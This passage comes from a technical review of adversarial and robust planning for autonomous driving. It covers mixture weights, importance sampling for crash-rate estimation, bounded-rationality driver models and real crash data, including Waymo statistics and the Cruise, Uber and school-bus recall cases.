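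The formula is also a coherent risk measure. If every listed behavior has nonzero nominal probability, it is a weighted average of CVaR at α = 1 and CVaR as α approaches 0. So the ideal version of Zhao and Soatto's method uses a risk measure from the family they set out to avoid, though one that never ignores good outcomes. Their actual planner is less pessimistic than the formula because it averages over eight steered samples instead of finding the worst path.

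The floor does not protect against a badly chosen list. If the list includes the driver who hits the car whatever it does, the mixture adds the same 1000w to every action. For any w below 1, the ranking then depends only on the nominal average, and the policy goes. Because the adversary's whole share is spent on the unavoidable crash, the policy is no longer protected against a driver who closes the gap. Something similar could happen if the diffusion model can be steered into every candidate plan, which may be why the score fell so far when all the predictions were dangerous.

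### Where the weight should come from

Zhao and Soatto's weight of 0.8 is reasonable for their benchmark, where every scene contains a jaywalker or a driver running a red light, but it is little evidence of what weight would suit roads where such behavior is rare. A suitable weight also depends on the scale of the costs, so a weight tuned with one cost function can't be carried over to another. Their planner's cost is bounded, which limits the penalty for a crash. If every cost in the merge example were capped at 10, the policy would go at any weight up to 0.47, instead of only up to 0.0008.

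A designer who wants w to describe real traffic could start from crash records. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes using crash rates to guide the near misses that a simulator generates. But w should measure how often dangerous behavior occurs, and most dangerous behavior ends without a crash because someone brakes or swerves. A w based on crash rates is therefore too low, which can change the policy's choice. Suppose a car has one merge-like encounter per mile. The police-reported rate of one crash per 530,000 miles then gives a w of about 0.000002, and the policy goes. Henry Liu, who directs the Mcity test facility at the University of Michigan, says in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) that near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing. Counting near misses at that ratio raises w to about 0.002, and the policy creeps.

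Driving logs can put an upper limit on w. If the nominal model explains all the behavior in n independent merges, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This limit is low enough to creep after about 100 merges and to go after 3,800, compared with 2,900 and 3.9 million under the total variation bound. It needs fewer merges because it makes the strong assumption that the nominal model is exactly right about everyone outside the share w. Behavior that the model doesn't explain is also hard to recognize, since a driver who closes the gap may be the one in a thousand that the model already predicts.

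### Simulating danger often and counting it rarely

A mixture planner's score is deliberately pessimistic, so it is no estimate of how often the car will crash. To get one, a tester can use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous behavior often and gives each simulated episode a weight that undoes the exaggeration. Let x be everything the other road users do in an episode, p̂(x) its probability in the nominal model and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Then

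crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ (crash in episode k) × W(xₖ), where W(x) = p̂(x) / q(x)

Each term is W if episode k ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash probability under the nominal model, as long as the simulation can produce every crash that the nominal model can.

Suppose a policy always chooses GO and crashes whenever the other driver closes the gap, which happens with a nominal probability of 0.001. In 1,000 ordinary simulated merges, the tester expects one crash, and the standard error of the estimated crash rate is about as large as the rate itself. If drivers instead close the gap in 10% of simulated merges, the tester expects 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so the expected estimate is still 100 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.001, but the standard error is only 9.5% of the rate. Ordinary simulation would need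 about 111,000 merges to match that precision.

A bad choice of q can make estimates less accurate than ordinary simulation does. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. The problem arises when q makes some crashes rarer than they are in the nominal model. Most batches miss these crashes and underestimate the crash rate, but when one does occur, it gets a huge weight. Drawing a fixed share 1 − ε of episodes from the nominal model prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 1/(1 − ε).

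Over a long episode, W is the product of one ratio for each maneuver. If the simulation distorts the behavior of many cars at many steps, W varies enormously between episodes and the estimate becomes unreliable, so the adversary should rarely interfere.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to control the timing of dangerous behavior. Their nominal model, built from large naturalistic driving datasets, gives probabilities ten times a second for 33 maneuvers (31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side). At a critical moment, the program picks the most dangerous nearby vehicle and the most dangerous maneuver for it. The network sets only the probability of that maneuver. All other vehicles follow the nominal model, so most of the ratios in W equal 1.

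The network's reward depends on how much the weighted estimate varies, so the network learns to make testing efficient rather than just to cause crashes. The rarity problem that Liu and Feng describe makes this hard to learn. Dense reinforcement learning removes every state in which no maneuver would affect the chance of a crash and joins the remaining states. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cannot increase its variance. On a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause crashes, the method discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned successfully, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

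The training data came from a fixed sampler that chose the dangerous maneuver with probability 0.01. When the network gathered its own data instead, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate because the network could not learn about crashes caused by maneuvers it never tried.

| Test | Ordinary runs needed | Runs with dense learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
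| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Each figure is the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. On the two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. Weighting the crashes corrected the estimate for this increase. The speed-up was only a tenth as large as the increase because the weights were uneven. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough.

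The track results need the most careful interpretation, though they look the most impressive. The researchers drove a real car on an empty track among virtual vehicles. Even the accelerated test would have taken about 10,000 laps with the data-driven traffic models, so they used simpler ones. The runs therefore measure the car's crash rate in simplified traffic, and their speed-up is not directly comparable with the first three.

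### From testing to training

Feng and colleagues left training for later work. University of Michigan Engineering reports that a team including some of the same researchers has since trained driving policies on both near misses and crashes, and that a vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% in tests at Mcity. The announcement includes neither the crash rates nor the measure behind that figure. Liu calls the difficulty a "seesaw problem", in which training to fix one failure is followed by another that nobody anticipated.

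Anyone who uses importance sampling in training has to decide whether to keep the weights. In the merge example, suppose drivers close the gap in 10% of the simulated episodes and the other two behaviors keep their usual proportions.

| Average cost in training | GO | CREEP | WAIT | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weights | 1.49 | 2.20 | 5 | GO |
| Without weights | 100.4 | 11.9 | 5 | WAIT |

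With the weights, the policy learns faster but still minimizes ordinary expected cost, so it is no more cautious than before. If the designer omits them, the policy minimizes expected cost in a world where one driver in ten closes the gap, which amounts to choosing a mixture weight of about 0.1, perhaps unintentionally. A developer who adds dangerous scenes to the training data should know which objective the policy is optimizing.

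Several recent methods deliberately change the proportions of rare and common events in training. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) gives every training sample a weight of at least 1 and raises the weight for rare braking or starting maneuvers, with the largest increases for the rarest. Importance weights would do the opposite and reduce the influence of events that the data over-represent. Wei and colleagues over-sample the rare attacked steps in CARRL.

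Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, take the selection of critical states further. They object to fine-tuning a policy on whole dangerous scenes, because these mix states the policy already handles with states from which no sequence of actions could save it. Their method first finds the states in which the existing policy will stay safe indefinitely. It then finds the states outside that set from which some other sequence of actions leads safely back, and trains a correction that applies only there. In simulations on 1,708 nuPlan scenes, the method reduced safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved driving performance.

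The correction changes the policy only where it is not already safe, so it can address rare hazards without making ordinary driving more timid. However, the theory treats the next state as fully determined by the current state and the car's action, with no probabilities for what other drivers do. The guarantee holds only if each disturbance leaves the car in a safe or recoverable state, and the method does not estimate how often this happens.

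### When the nominal model is wrong in the tail

Importance sampling removes the bias that the simulation introduces, but not the bias in p̂. If drivers close the gap in 0.2% of merges and the nominal model puts the rate at 0.1%, the weighted estimate of that rate converges to 0.1%, and more simulation only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. If the model assigns zero probability to closing the gap, every simulated crash gets a weight of zero and the policy appears perfectly safe. Small errors also multiply over an episode. If a dangerous maneuver takes ten steps and the model underestimates the probability of each by a sixth, the weight is too small by a factor of about six.

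*On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang and Lam, 2019) points out that estimates of rare events can be sensitive to the tails of the underlying model. For example, a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, each put about 5% of outcomes more than two standard deviations from the mean. But the probability of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean is one in 3.5 million under the normal distribution and one in 1,500 under the Student's t. A designer who fitted the wrong distribution to drivers' braking could match most of the data and still misjudge the probability of dangerous cases by a factor of more than 2,000.

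*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) notes that much of the research on rare-event estimation assumes an accurate model and concentrates on computing efficiently with it. Techniques like importance sampling reduce the computation but not the uncertainty about the model, as *Robust Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulations with Uncertain Parametric Input Model* (Baik, Ko and Byon, 2023) also observes. The speed-ups of Feng and colleagues therefore apply to simulated runs and don't reduce the real driving needed to check p̂. Estimating a tail probability p directly takes on the order of 1/p observations, according to *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025). Assuming a shape for the tail lowers that number but makes the estimate depend on the assumption.

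The simulated episodes can at least show how much the estimated crash rate depends on p̂. Since p̂ enters only through the weights, a tester can replace it with another model and recompute the crash rate without running new simulations. In the merge example, if the probability of a closed gap is 0.002, each of the 100 simulated crashes gets a weight of 0.02 and the estimate doubles. Repeating this for every model in an uncertainty set gives the worst crash rate in the set. The set can even include models that give some probability to behavior p̂ rules out, provided the simulation produced that behavior often enough.

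## Adversaries with limited rationality

A contamination mixture limits how often the adversary acts dangerously. A designer can instead limit how well the adversary chooses, so that it often misses the most damaging behavior. Economists call this kind of imperfect choice bounded rationality. Researchers use it in adversarial training to weaken an opponent whose objective is still to make the policy fail, and in traffic modeling to describe drivers who want to arrive safely but sometimes choose badly.

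### Quantal response and level-k reasoning

Quantal response is a model of choice in which worse actions are less likely but never impossible. In its most common form, the logit, a driver who would pay cost cᵢ for action i chooses it with probability

pᵢ = exp(−λcᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−λcⱼ)

where λ is the driver's rationality, the inverse of a temperature. At λ = 0 the driver picks at random, and as λ grows the driver almost always picks the cheapest action. The odds between two actions depend only on λ times the difference in their costs.

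Suppose the policy's car has chosen GO in the merge example. The other driver's own costs are then 2 for yielding, 10 for holding speed and 1000 for closing the gap. With a rationality of 0.1, the driver yields in 69% of merges and holds speed in nearly all the rest.

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's action probabilities are a quantal response to the other players' actual probabilities, so each player allows for the others' errors. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this equilibrium concept in 1995. As the players' rationality grows without limit, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

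Level-k reasoning limits how deeply a player reasons about other players. In *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021), a level-0 driver follows preset rules without considering what others might do. A level-1 driver makes the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on. Behavior at the higher levels therefore depends on the level-0 rule. In the merge example, a level-1 car creeps if level-0 drivers hold speed, goes if they yield, and waits if they pick among the three behaviors at random.

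A level-k driver can also make mistakes when the people around it reason at a different level than it expects. Köprülü and Yıldız therefore let a simulated driver choose its level anew at every step. They tested this in a highway merge, taking the road layout and typical speeds and spacing from recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They report more realistic behavior than with fixed levels.

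### Softening an adversary that wants a crash

To weaken a zero-sum adversary, a designer can reward it for being unpredictable. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread, and the adversary maximizes

E_p[c] + α H(p)

where c is the cost to the policy's car, H is entropy and α is the temperature. The solution gives behavior i a probability proportional to exp(cᵢ/α). This is a quantal response by someone who profits from the car's losses.

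The formula matches the exponential reweighting behind ADV-0, except that every behavior starts with the same probability instead of its probability under a nominal model. At high temperatures, an adversary with an entropy bonus therefore behaves like random traffic, whereas one with a KL penalty behaves like ordinary traffic. In the merge example, random traffic closes the gap in a third of merges, compared with one in a thousand for ordinary traffic. The average cost is then 337 for GO and 35 for CREEP. Lower temperatures only raise these costs, so the policy waits at every temperature.

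Entropy makes training more stable. In the merge example, it stops the basic alternating loop from cycling, because once the policy waits, an adversary with an entropy bonus plays all three behaviors equally often, and waiting remains the best response.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, combine the bonus with a training schedule. Their method, QARL, starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and makes it more rational as the policy improves. In each round, QARL draws several temperatures from a distribution and trains the adversary and then the policy at those temperatures. It then moves the distribution toward a target whose average temperature is 0.001. Each move must be small and keep the policy's expected return above a chosen minimum.

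The main tests were 15 simulated control problems, such as making a one-legged robot hop, in which the adversary applied disruptive forces. None of the tests involved driving. The table gives the change in performance relative to ordinary reinforcement learning without an adversary.

| Training method | Against a newly trained adversary | With altered mass, friction and similar properties |
|---|---|---|
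| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| Alternating loop of Pinto and colleagues | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| QARL's schedule applied to the adversary's strength | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Preset schedule for the adversary's strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because that method adjusts difficulty automatically in the same way, but limits the adversary's force instead of its rationality. Its poor results suggest that, on these tasks, limiting the adversary's rationality early in training works better than limiting its force. In a further test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and withstood winds four times as strong as those in training.

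QARL still leads to the minimax policy, since its schedule is meant to end with an almost fully rational adversary. A designer who finds minimax too cautious would have to stop the schedule early. In traffic, the designer would also need to replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, so that a less rational adversary drives more like ordinary people.

### Players who are also risk-averse

Recent work on multi-agent learning gives the players goals of their own and lets each one prepare for surprises from the others. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which Mazumdar and colleagues proposed, a common choice is for each player to minimize

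τ ln E[ exp(c / τ) ] − H(x) / λ

where x is the player's own mix of actions, c is its average cost under that mix for a given action by the others, and the expectation covers what the others actually do. The first term is entropic risk, so each player evaluates its options against an imagined adversary that pays τ for each unit of KL divergence. The second term makes the player's choice imperfect. The nominal model here is the other players' equilibrium behavior, not a model learned from logs.

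One advantage of the risk-averse equilibrium is that it can be unique. The merge example has two Nash equilibria, and a program that has to pick one may switch to the other after a tiny change in the estimated costs. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk-averse equilibrium changes at most in proportion to the error in the payoffs. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions on risk aversion and rationality that make the equilibrium unique and let a learning algorithm find it.

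More risk aversion is not always better. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) includes games with unlimited actions in which the risk can be infinite whatever the player does. The objective then cannot rank the player's options. Minimax training has the same problem when the adversary can cause an unavoidable crash.

Gonzales and colleagues tested their method on two cooperative games, neither involving driving. In Stag Hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but a player who tries it alone earns nothing. The most risk-averse players settled for hares, earning a team return of about 20 instead of 60, and lost little when their partner behaved erratically. In Overcooked, two players prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. When the partner made a fixed, unhelpful move 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse players kept 60% to 80%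 of their usual score. Players with bounded rationality but no risk aversion kept less than 40%, as did players trained with Nash equilibria.

Bounded rationality alone did not make the players robust. These players also did no better than the Nash players when paired with partners trained by other methods, and Gonzales and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from risk aversion.

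Anyone who copies a risk setting from this literature should check whether larger values mean more or less caution. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) uses the inverse of τ, so a larger value gives the imagined adversary more freedom and makes the player more cautious. Gonzales and colleagues define their setting the same way, but in discussing their experiments they describe the players with smaller values as the cautious ones.

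### What drivers did at one intersection

Quantal response can also describe real drivers if the formula uses their own losses instead of the policy's. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) tests which kind of imperfect reasoning fits drivers best, using drone footage of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The footage covers 3,649 vehicles, 264 pedestrians and 43,765 decision points. For each turning vehicle, the paper sets up a new game every second with the drivers whose paths could conflict with its own. Each driver first picks a maneuver, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory to carry it out.

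They compared 25 models from three families, all with quantal errors:

- Level-0 drivers, who are either optimists or pessimists. An optimist picks the maneuver with the best possible outcome, and a pessimist picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad.
- A mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers, in roughly equal numbers.
- Drivers who aim for a Nash equilibrium and depart from it with a probability that falls exponentially with the utility they would lose.

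The third family fit best, as long as drivers considered several possible trajectories for each maneuver by the others. The two best-fitting models included the most extreme trajectories that each maneuver allowed. The equilibrium model with only one trajectory per maneuver predicted held-out decisions worse than any other model.

The pessimists in the first family choose maneuvers the way a minimax policy does. Their weaker fit is some evidence that these drivers did not treat everyone else as an opponent, which supports the earlier argument about payoffs. The best-fitting model also differs from a quantal response equilibrium, because each driver makes mistakes but expects none from others.

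Rationality varied more between situations than between models. In one of the two best-fitting models, average rationality was 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for drivers in the middle of a right turn. A simulator with one rationality value for all situations would therefore get many error rates wrong.

The model may be unreliable for dangerous decisions even though it fits ordinary ones well. Sarkar and Czarnecki chose the utility weights by hand. Failing to wait for a pedestrian with the right of way reduces utility by 1, while extra progress can add at most 0.25. The model's average rationality is 57 when a pedestrian is present. If nothing else changes, the net loss of at least 0.75 puts the predicted probability of this failure below one in a billion billion. The footage could hardly correct such an estimate, since an error that occurs once in a million decisions has about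 a 4% chance of appearing in the 43,765 decisions recorded.

Sarkar and Czarnecki recognize part of this problem. They warn against evaluating models only with risk figures derived from the exponential curve, and call for research into the situations where improbable events occur. They also point out that an apparent error may be a sensible choice by someone with different priorities.

### A left turn across traffic

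In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let drivers' rationality change during an encounter. A driver turning left and the nearest oncoming driver each choose an acceleration, trading off safety, travel time and right of way. A neural network learns the weights of these goals and a separate rationality for each driver at each distance from the point where their paths cross. The oncoming driver's rationality rises as they approach that point, while the turning driver's peaks 12 meters from it.

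The data came from 132 minutes of drone video of two intersections in Florida, which yielded 819 usable frames. The model predicted 78.8% of the turning drivers' choices and 78.5% of the oncoming drivers'. These figures are probably optimistic, because many frames may show the same few encounters (at 30 frames a second, 819 frames add up to only 27 seconds) and because Lian and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored best on the test frames. They don't say how well a Nash model predicts the same frames, so the results don't show that quantal errors improved the fit.

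In 1,000 simulated encounters with random starting positions and speeds, the fitted model had 19 collisions, compared with 15 for an untuned version and 23 for a Nash model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Encounter times differed more clearly, averaging 9.1 seconds with the fitted model and 10.2 with the Nash model.

The simulation can't show how driver errors cause crashes, because the simulated cars never draw an action at random. Far from the crossing point, each car uses the probability-weighted average of its possible accelerations. As it gets closer, it shifts toward the most likely option. A 1% chance of accelerating into another car's path therefore becomes a tiny increase in acceleration in every run, instead of a dangerous move in one run out of a hundred.

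### Rationality as a setting for simulated traffic

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies quantal response equilibrium to whole traffic scenes from the Waymo data and nuPlan. Each simulated driver has its own reward and trains by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, inside a simulator built on a motion-forecasting network. The paper measures fit by the number of bits needed to encode a real driver's action under the model, so fewer is better. EvoQRE needed 2.83 bits, compared with 3.44 for a method that assumes perfect rationality. A diffusion model with no game theory needed 2.87, but the difference between it and EvoQRE is within the variation between training runs.

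The rationality that best fit recorded driving averaged 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across scenes. It was about 9.1 for highway merges and 5.4 for unprotected left turns. These values can't be compared with those from Waterloo, because rationality depends on the scale of the rewards. Giving the drivers in a scene different values also improved a nuPlan measure of traffic realism from 0.847 to 0.863.

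Pham and colleagues propose lowering rationality to create dangerous scenes. In the next table, a near miss means less than three seconds to a collision.

| Rationality | Scenes with a near miss | Bits per action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2% | 2.96 |
| 5 | 21.6% | 2.85 |
| 10 | 14.7% | 2.81 |
| 15 | 8.1% | 2.88 |

The small difference between 2.81 and 2.96 bits per action adds up to a large loss of realism at low rationality. An eight-second scene contains 80 actions at ten per second, so the less rational model makes a whole recorded path about 4,000 times less likely.

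The theory behind EvoQRE also contains an error that matters for rare events. Pham and colleagues treat two equations for how the drivers' probabilities evolve as equivalent, but the equations settle at different values. The first leads to the logit formula. The second adds a constant flow of random changes, so the probability of a bad action falls only in inverse proportion to the harm. For a merge with GO and a rationality of 0.01, drivers close the gap once in 42,000 merges under the first equation and about once in 32 under the second. The two might be hard to tell apart using ordinary driving data, because they differ most for actions that almost nobody takes.

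Pham and colleagues acknowledge other limits of EvoQRE. Drivers in the model choose independently, so it cannot directly represent coordinated habits such as taking turns. The experiments all used recorded data or learned simulators, with at most eight vehicles.

### Errors that do not depend on the harm

Under quantal response, the odds of an error fall exponentially as the utility lost grows. In the merge example, closing the gap after GO gives the other driver 998 less utility than yielding. With a rationality parameter of 0.01, the odds of closing the gap rather than yielding are about 1 in 22,000. Doubling the utility difference squares the odds, to about 1 in 470 million.

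This can make a bolder action look safer. Closing the gap on a creeping car has a cost of only 100 for the other driver, so a driver with a rationality of 0.01 does it in 16% of merges. When the policy chooses GO, the same driver closes the gap once in 42,000 merges. The policy's expected cost is 4.8 for GO, 5 for WAIT and 18.3 for CREEP, so a policy trained with such drivers learns to go, relying on the severity of the crash to deter the other driver.

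Deterrence of this kind requires the other driver to notice the danger. Someone looking at a phone fails to brake just as often whether the result would be a dented bumper or a death, because they don't know what is about to happen. The same is true of a driver who looks but misjudges the car's speed. (The next section covers how often such errors appear in crash records.)

A single rationality value cannot represent both ordinary preferences and rare lapses. The table shows the results when a designer tries to match the nominal model in the merge example after GO.

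| Model of the other driver | Yields | Holds speed | Closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Rationality 0.37 | 95.1% | 4.9% | less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |
| Rationality 0.00625 | 51.2% | 48.7% | 0.1% |
| Rationality 0.37, but 1 driver in 320 unaware | 94.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |

A model with a rationality of 0.37 matches the common behaviors but gives the dangerous one almost no probability. Lowering the rationality enough to match the dangerous behavior makes the modeled drivers almost indifferent between yielding and holding speed. Risk aversion hardly helps the model with a rationality of 0.37, because a KL-penalized adversary would raise the chance of a closed gap to 0.1% only if the temperature fell below 3.

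The last row adds a separate kind of mistake. One driver in 320 wrongly believes that the policy's car is waiting and acts accordingly. If the car were waiting, closing the gap would carry a penalty of only 1, so these drivers do it 32% of the time. They are as rational as the other drivers and differ only in this belief. Doubling the crash penalty does not change the row, because these drivers don't expect a crash. Like the fixed share of dangerous behavior in a contamination mixture, they set a minimum rate of gap closing that does not shrink as the harm grows.

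None of the fitted models above includes a separate share of unaware drivers. At Waterloo, every simulated driver knows where the other relevant vehicles are. The closest substitute is the optimistic level-0 driver, who would make the same choice as an unaware driver in the merge example. Sarkar and Czarnecki combined optimists only with level-1 drivers, not with the equilibrium players who fit best. A natural next step would be to add a small share of optimists to the equilibrium model.

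Lian and colleagues mention lack of awareness and misjudged gaps in their introduction, but their model has no separate term for either. Letting rationality vary with distance can account for some of these errors, but only by making the driver more careless about everything at that distance. Pham and colleagues represent a distracted driver as one with low rationality, who chooses erratically all the time but still avoids the worst outcomes more reliably than any others. A person reading a message, by contrast, may keep a steady speed and lane position until the car ahead brakes. In Köprülü and Yıldız's merging model, drivers learn to change their level of reasoning when it benefits them, which represents adaptation rather than lapses.

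Recorded traffic could show whether a separate term for unaware drivers is needed. If errors follow the logit formula, the logarithm of their frequency should fall in a straight line as the utility lost increases. If some drivers are unaware, the line should flatten at high losses. At one lapse per 320 decisions, the Waterloo data would contain about 140 lapses, although decisions one second apart are not independent and many lapses would cause no visible error. The flat part would give a direct estimate of how often drivers make mistakes that the threat of harm does not prevent.

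## What real rare hazards look like and which objectives represent them

Under quantal response, drivers avoid an error more reliably the more it would harm them, but distracted drivers don't behave this way. Crash reports, recalls and investigations give some idea of how much this exception matters. They also describe hazards that an adversary controlling the surrounding traffic could not produce, such as a chain hung across a parking lot.

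### What happens just before a crash

NHTSA sorts crashes by pre-crash scenario, which describes how the vehicles were moving and what made a collision imminent. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) defines 37 scenarios from 2004 data on 5.9 million police-reported crashes. The most common, at 16%, was a stopped vehicle ahead. Losing control and leaving the road, when the driver had not been maneuvering, made up 15% of crashes but 27% of functional years lost. This measure adds years of life lost to death and years of ability lost to injury.

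Neither of those scenarios requires another road user. A driving policy won't fall asleep and drift off the road, but it may meet a human driver who has drifted into its lane.

*Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) updated the list to 36 scenarios in nine groups, such as rear-end, lane-change and crossing-path crashes. The nine groups cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones. A designer who limited the adversary to these groups would still leave out roughly 1,600 fatal crashes a year.

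A scenario describes movement and not its cause, so hitting a stopped car falls into the same category whether the driver was texting or speeding. NHTSA counts some causes, including distraction, separately. According to its *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), police reports attributed 12% of crashes, 8% of fatal crashes and 3,208 deaths to distraction. These are probably undercounts, because some police report forms have no field for distraction. An estimate based on observing drivers is that 29% of all crashes in 2019 involved distraction, and that these crashes killed 10,546 people.

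Speeding-related deaths fell by 625, or 5.2%, in 2024, according to NHTSA. This implies a total of about 11,400 for the year. Alcohol-impaired driving deaths fell by 478, or 3.9%, to about 11,800. The two totals overlap because a drunk driver may also speed. Among collisions between vehicles, angle collisions killed the most people, about 8,400, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*. They include many crashes caused by running a red light, but also many caused by misjudged turns.

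The situations in which people crash are rare in ordinary driving. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) compared national crash data with 34.5 million miles recorded in volunteers' cars. Turns at junctions made up 2.3% of randomly sampled driving but involved 27.3% of the vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes. Part of this twelvefold gap arises because only the crash figure includes turns by other vehicles.

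The same recordings make it harder to set a mixture weight from near misses. They contain about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes that required evasive action, a ratio of 3.5 to 1, whereas Henry Liu gives a thousandfold ratio for simulated testing. Crashes and near-crashes together occurred about once per 3,800 miles. With one merge-like encounter per mile, as assumed earlier, the weight would be about 0.00026, and the policy would go instead of creeping as it did under the thousandfold ratio. The policy's choice can therefore depend on how close a call must be to count as a near miss.

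### Crashes involving driverless cars

The largest published record comes from an operator, Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That rate is 82% lower than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo raises the benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower.

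The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance. It includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
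| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Secondary crashes make up 13%, compared with 5%. In both types, the car's policy often has little influence over the outcome.

Waymo's peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer data show the same reduction.

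Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar overall result by a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the companies' incident reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles through 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit a Waymo car 13 times and a Waymo car hit another vehicle twice. The analysis is independent, but it uses Waymo's mileage figures and, like Waymo's own comparison, leaves out freeways.

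*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA staff analysis, classified 1,437 crashes of light vehicles from July 2021 through June 2025. The data cover several companies and include very minor contact. In rear-end crashes with no safety driver on board, the automated car was the one struck in 256 of 262 cases. In about 60% of all crashes with the automation engaged, the automated car was standing still.

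A car that is struck may have contributed to the crash by braking abruptly or stopping in an awkward place. But many crashes in which a car is struck would be of little use in training. If an adversary can drive into the back of a car waiting at a red light, the policy can do almost nothing about it, and minimax training has the same problem as with any driver who hits the car whatever it does.

Crash records show only the hazards that drivers failed to avoid. Crash records from human drivers include many failures that a policy may not share, and Waymo's crash records leave out the situations its cars handled well. Neither gives the distribution of hazards that a new policy would face.

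### Cases from investigations and recalls

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected her several seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Handling this situation would have required software that allowed for both a person in the middle of the road and errors in its own object labels.

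In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her while trying to pull over. The dragging probably made her injuries worse, according to Teoh and colleagues. To avoid this, the robotaxi would have had to account for the possibility that a collision in the next lane would put a person in front of it and, after the impact, that she might be underneath.

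In 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing lights and then kept going, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the next month. The NTSB is investigating an incident that happened after the update, on January 12, 2026, and similar ones in Austin, Texas.

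In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents occurred after the update, though Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The cars would have had to account for the chance that a child might still cross, even when the road looked clear, and keep stopping for the bus.

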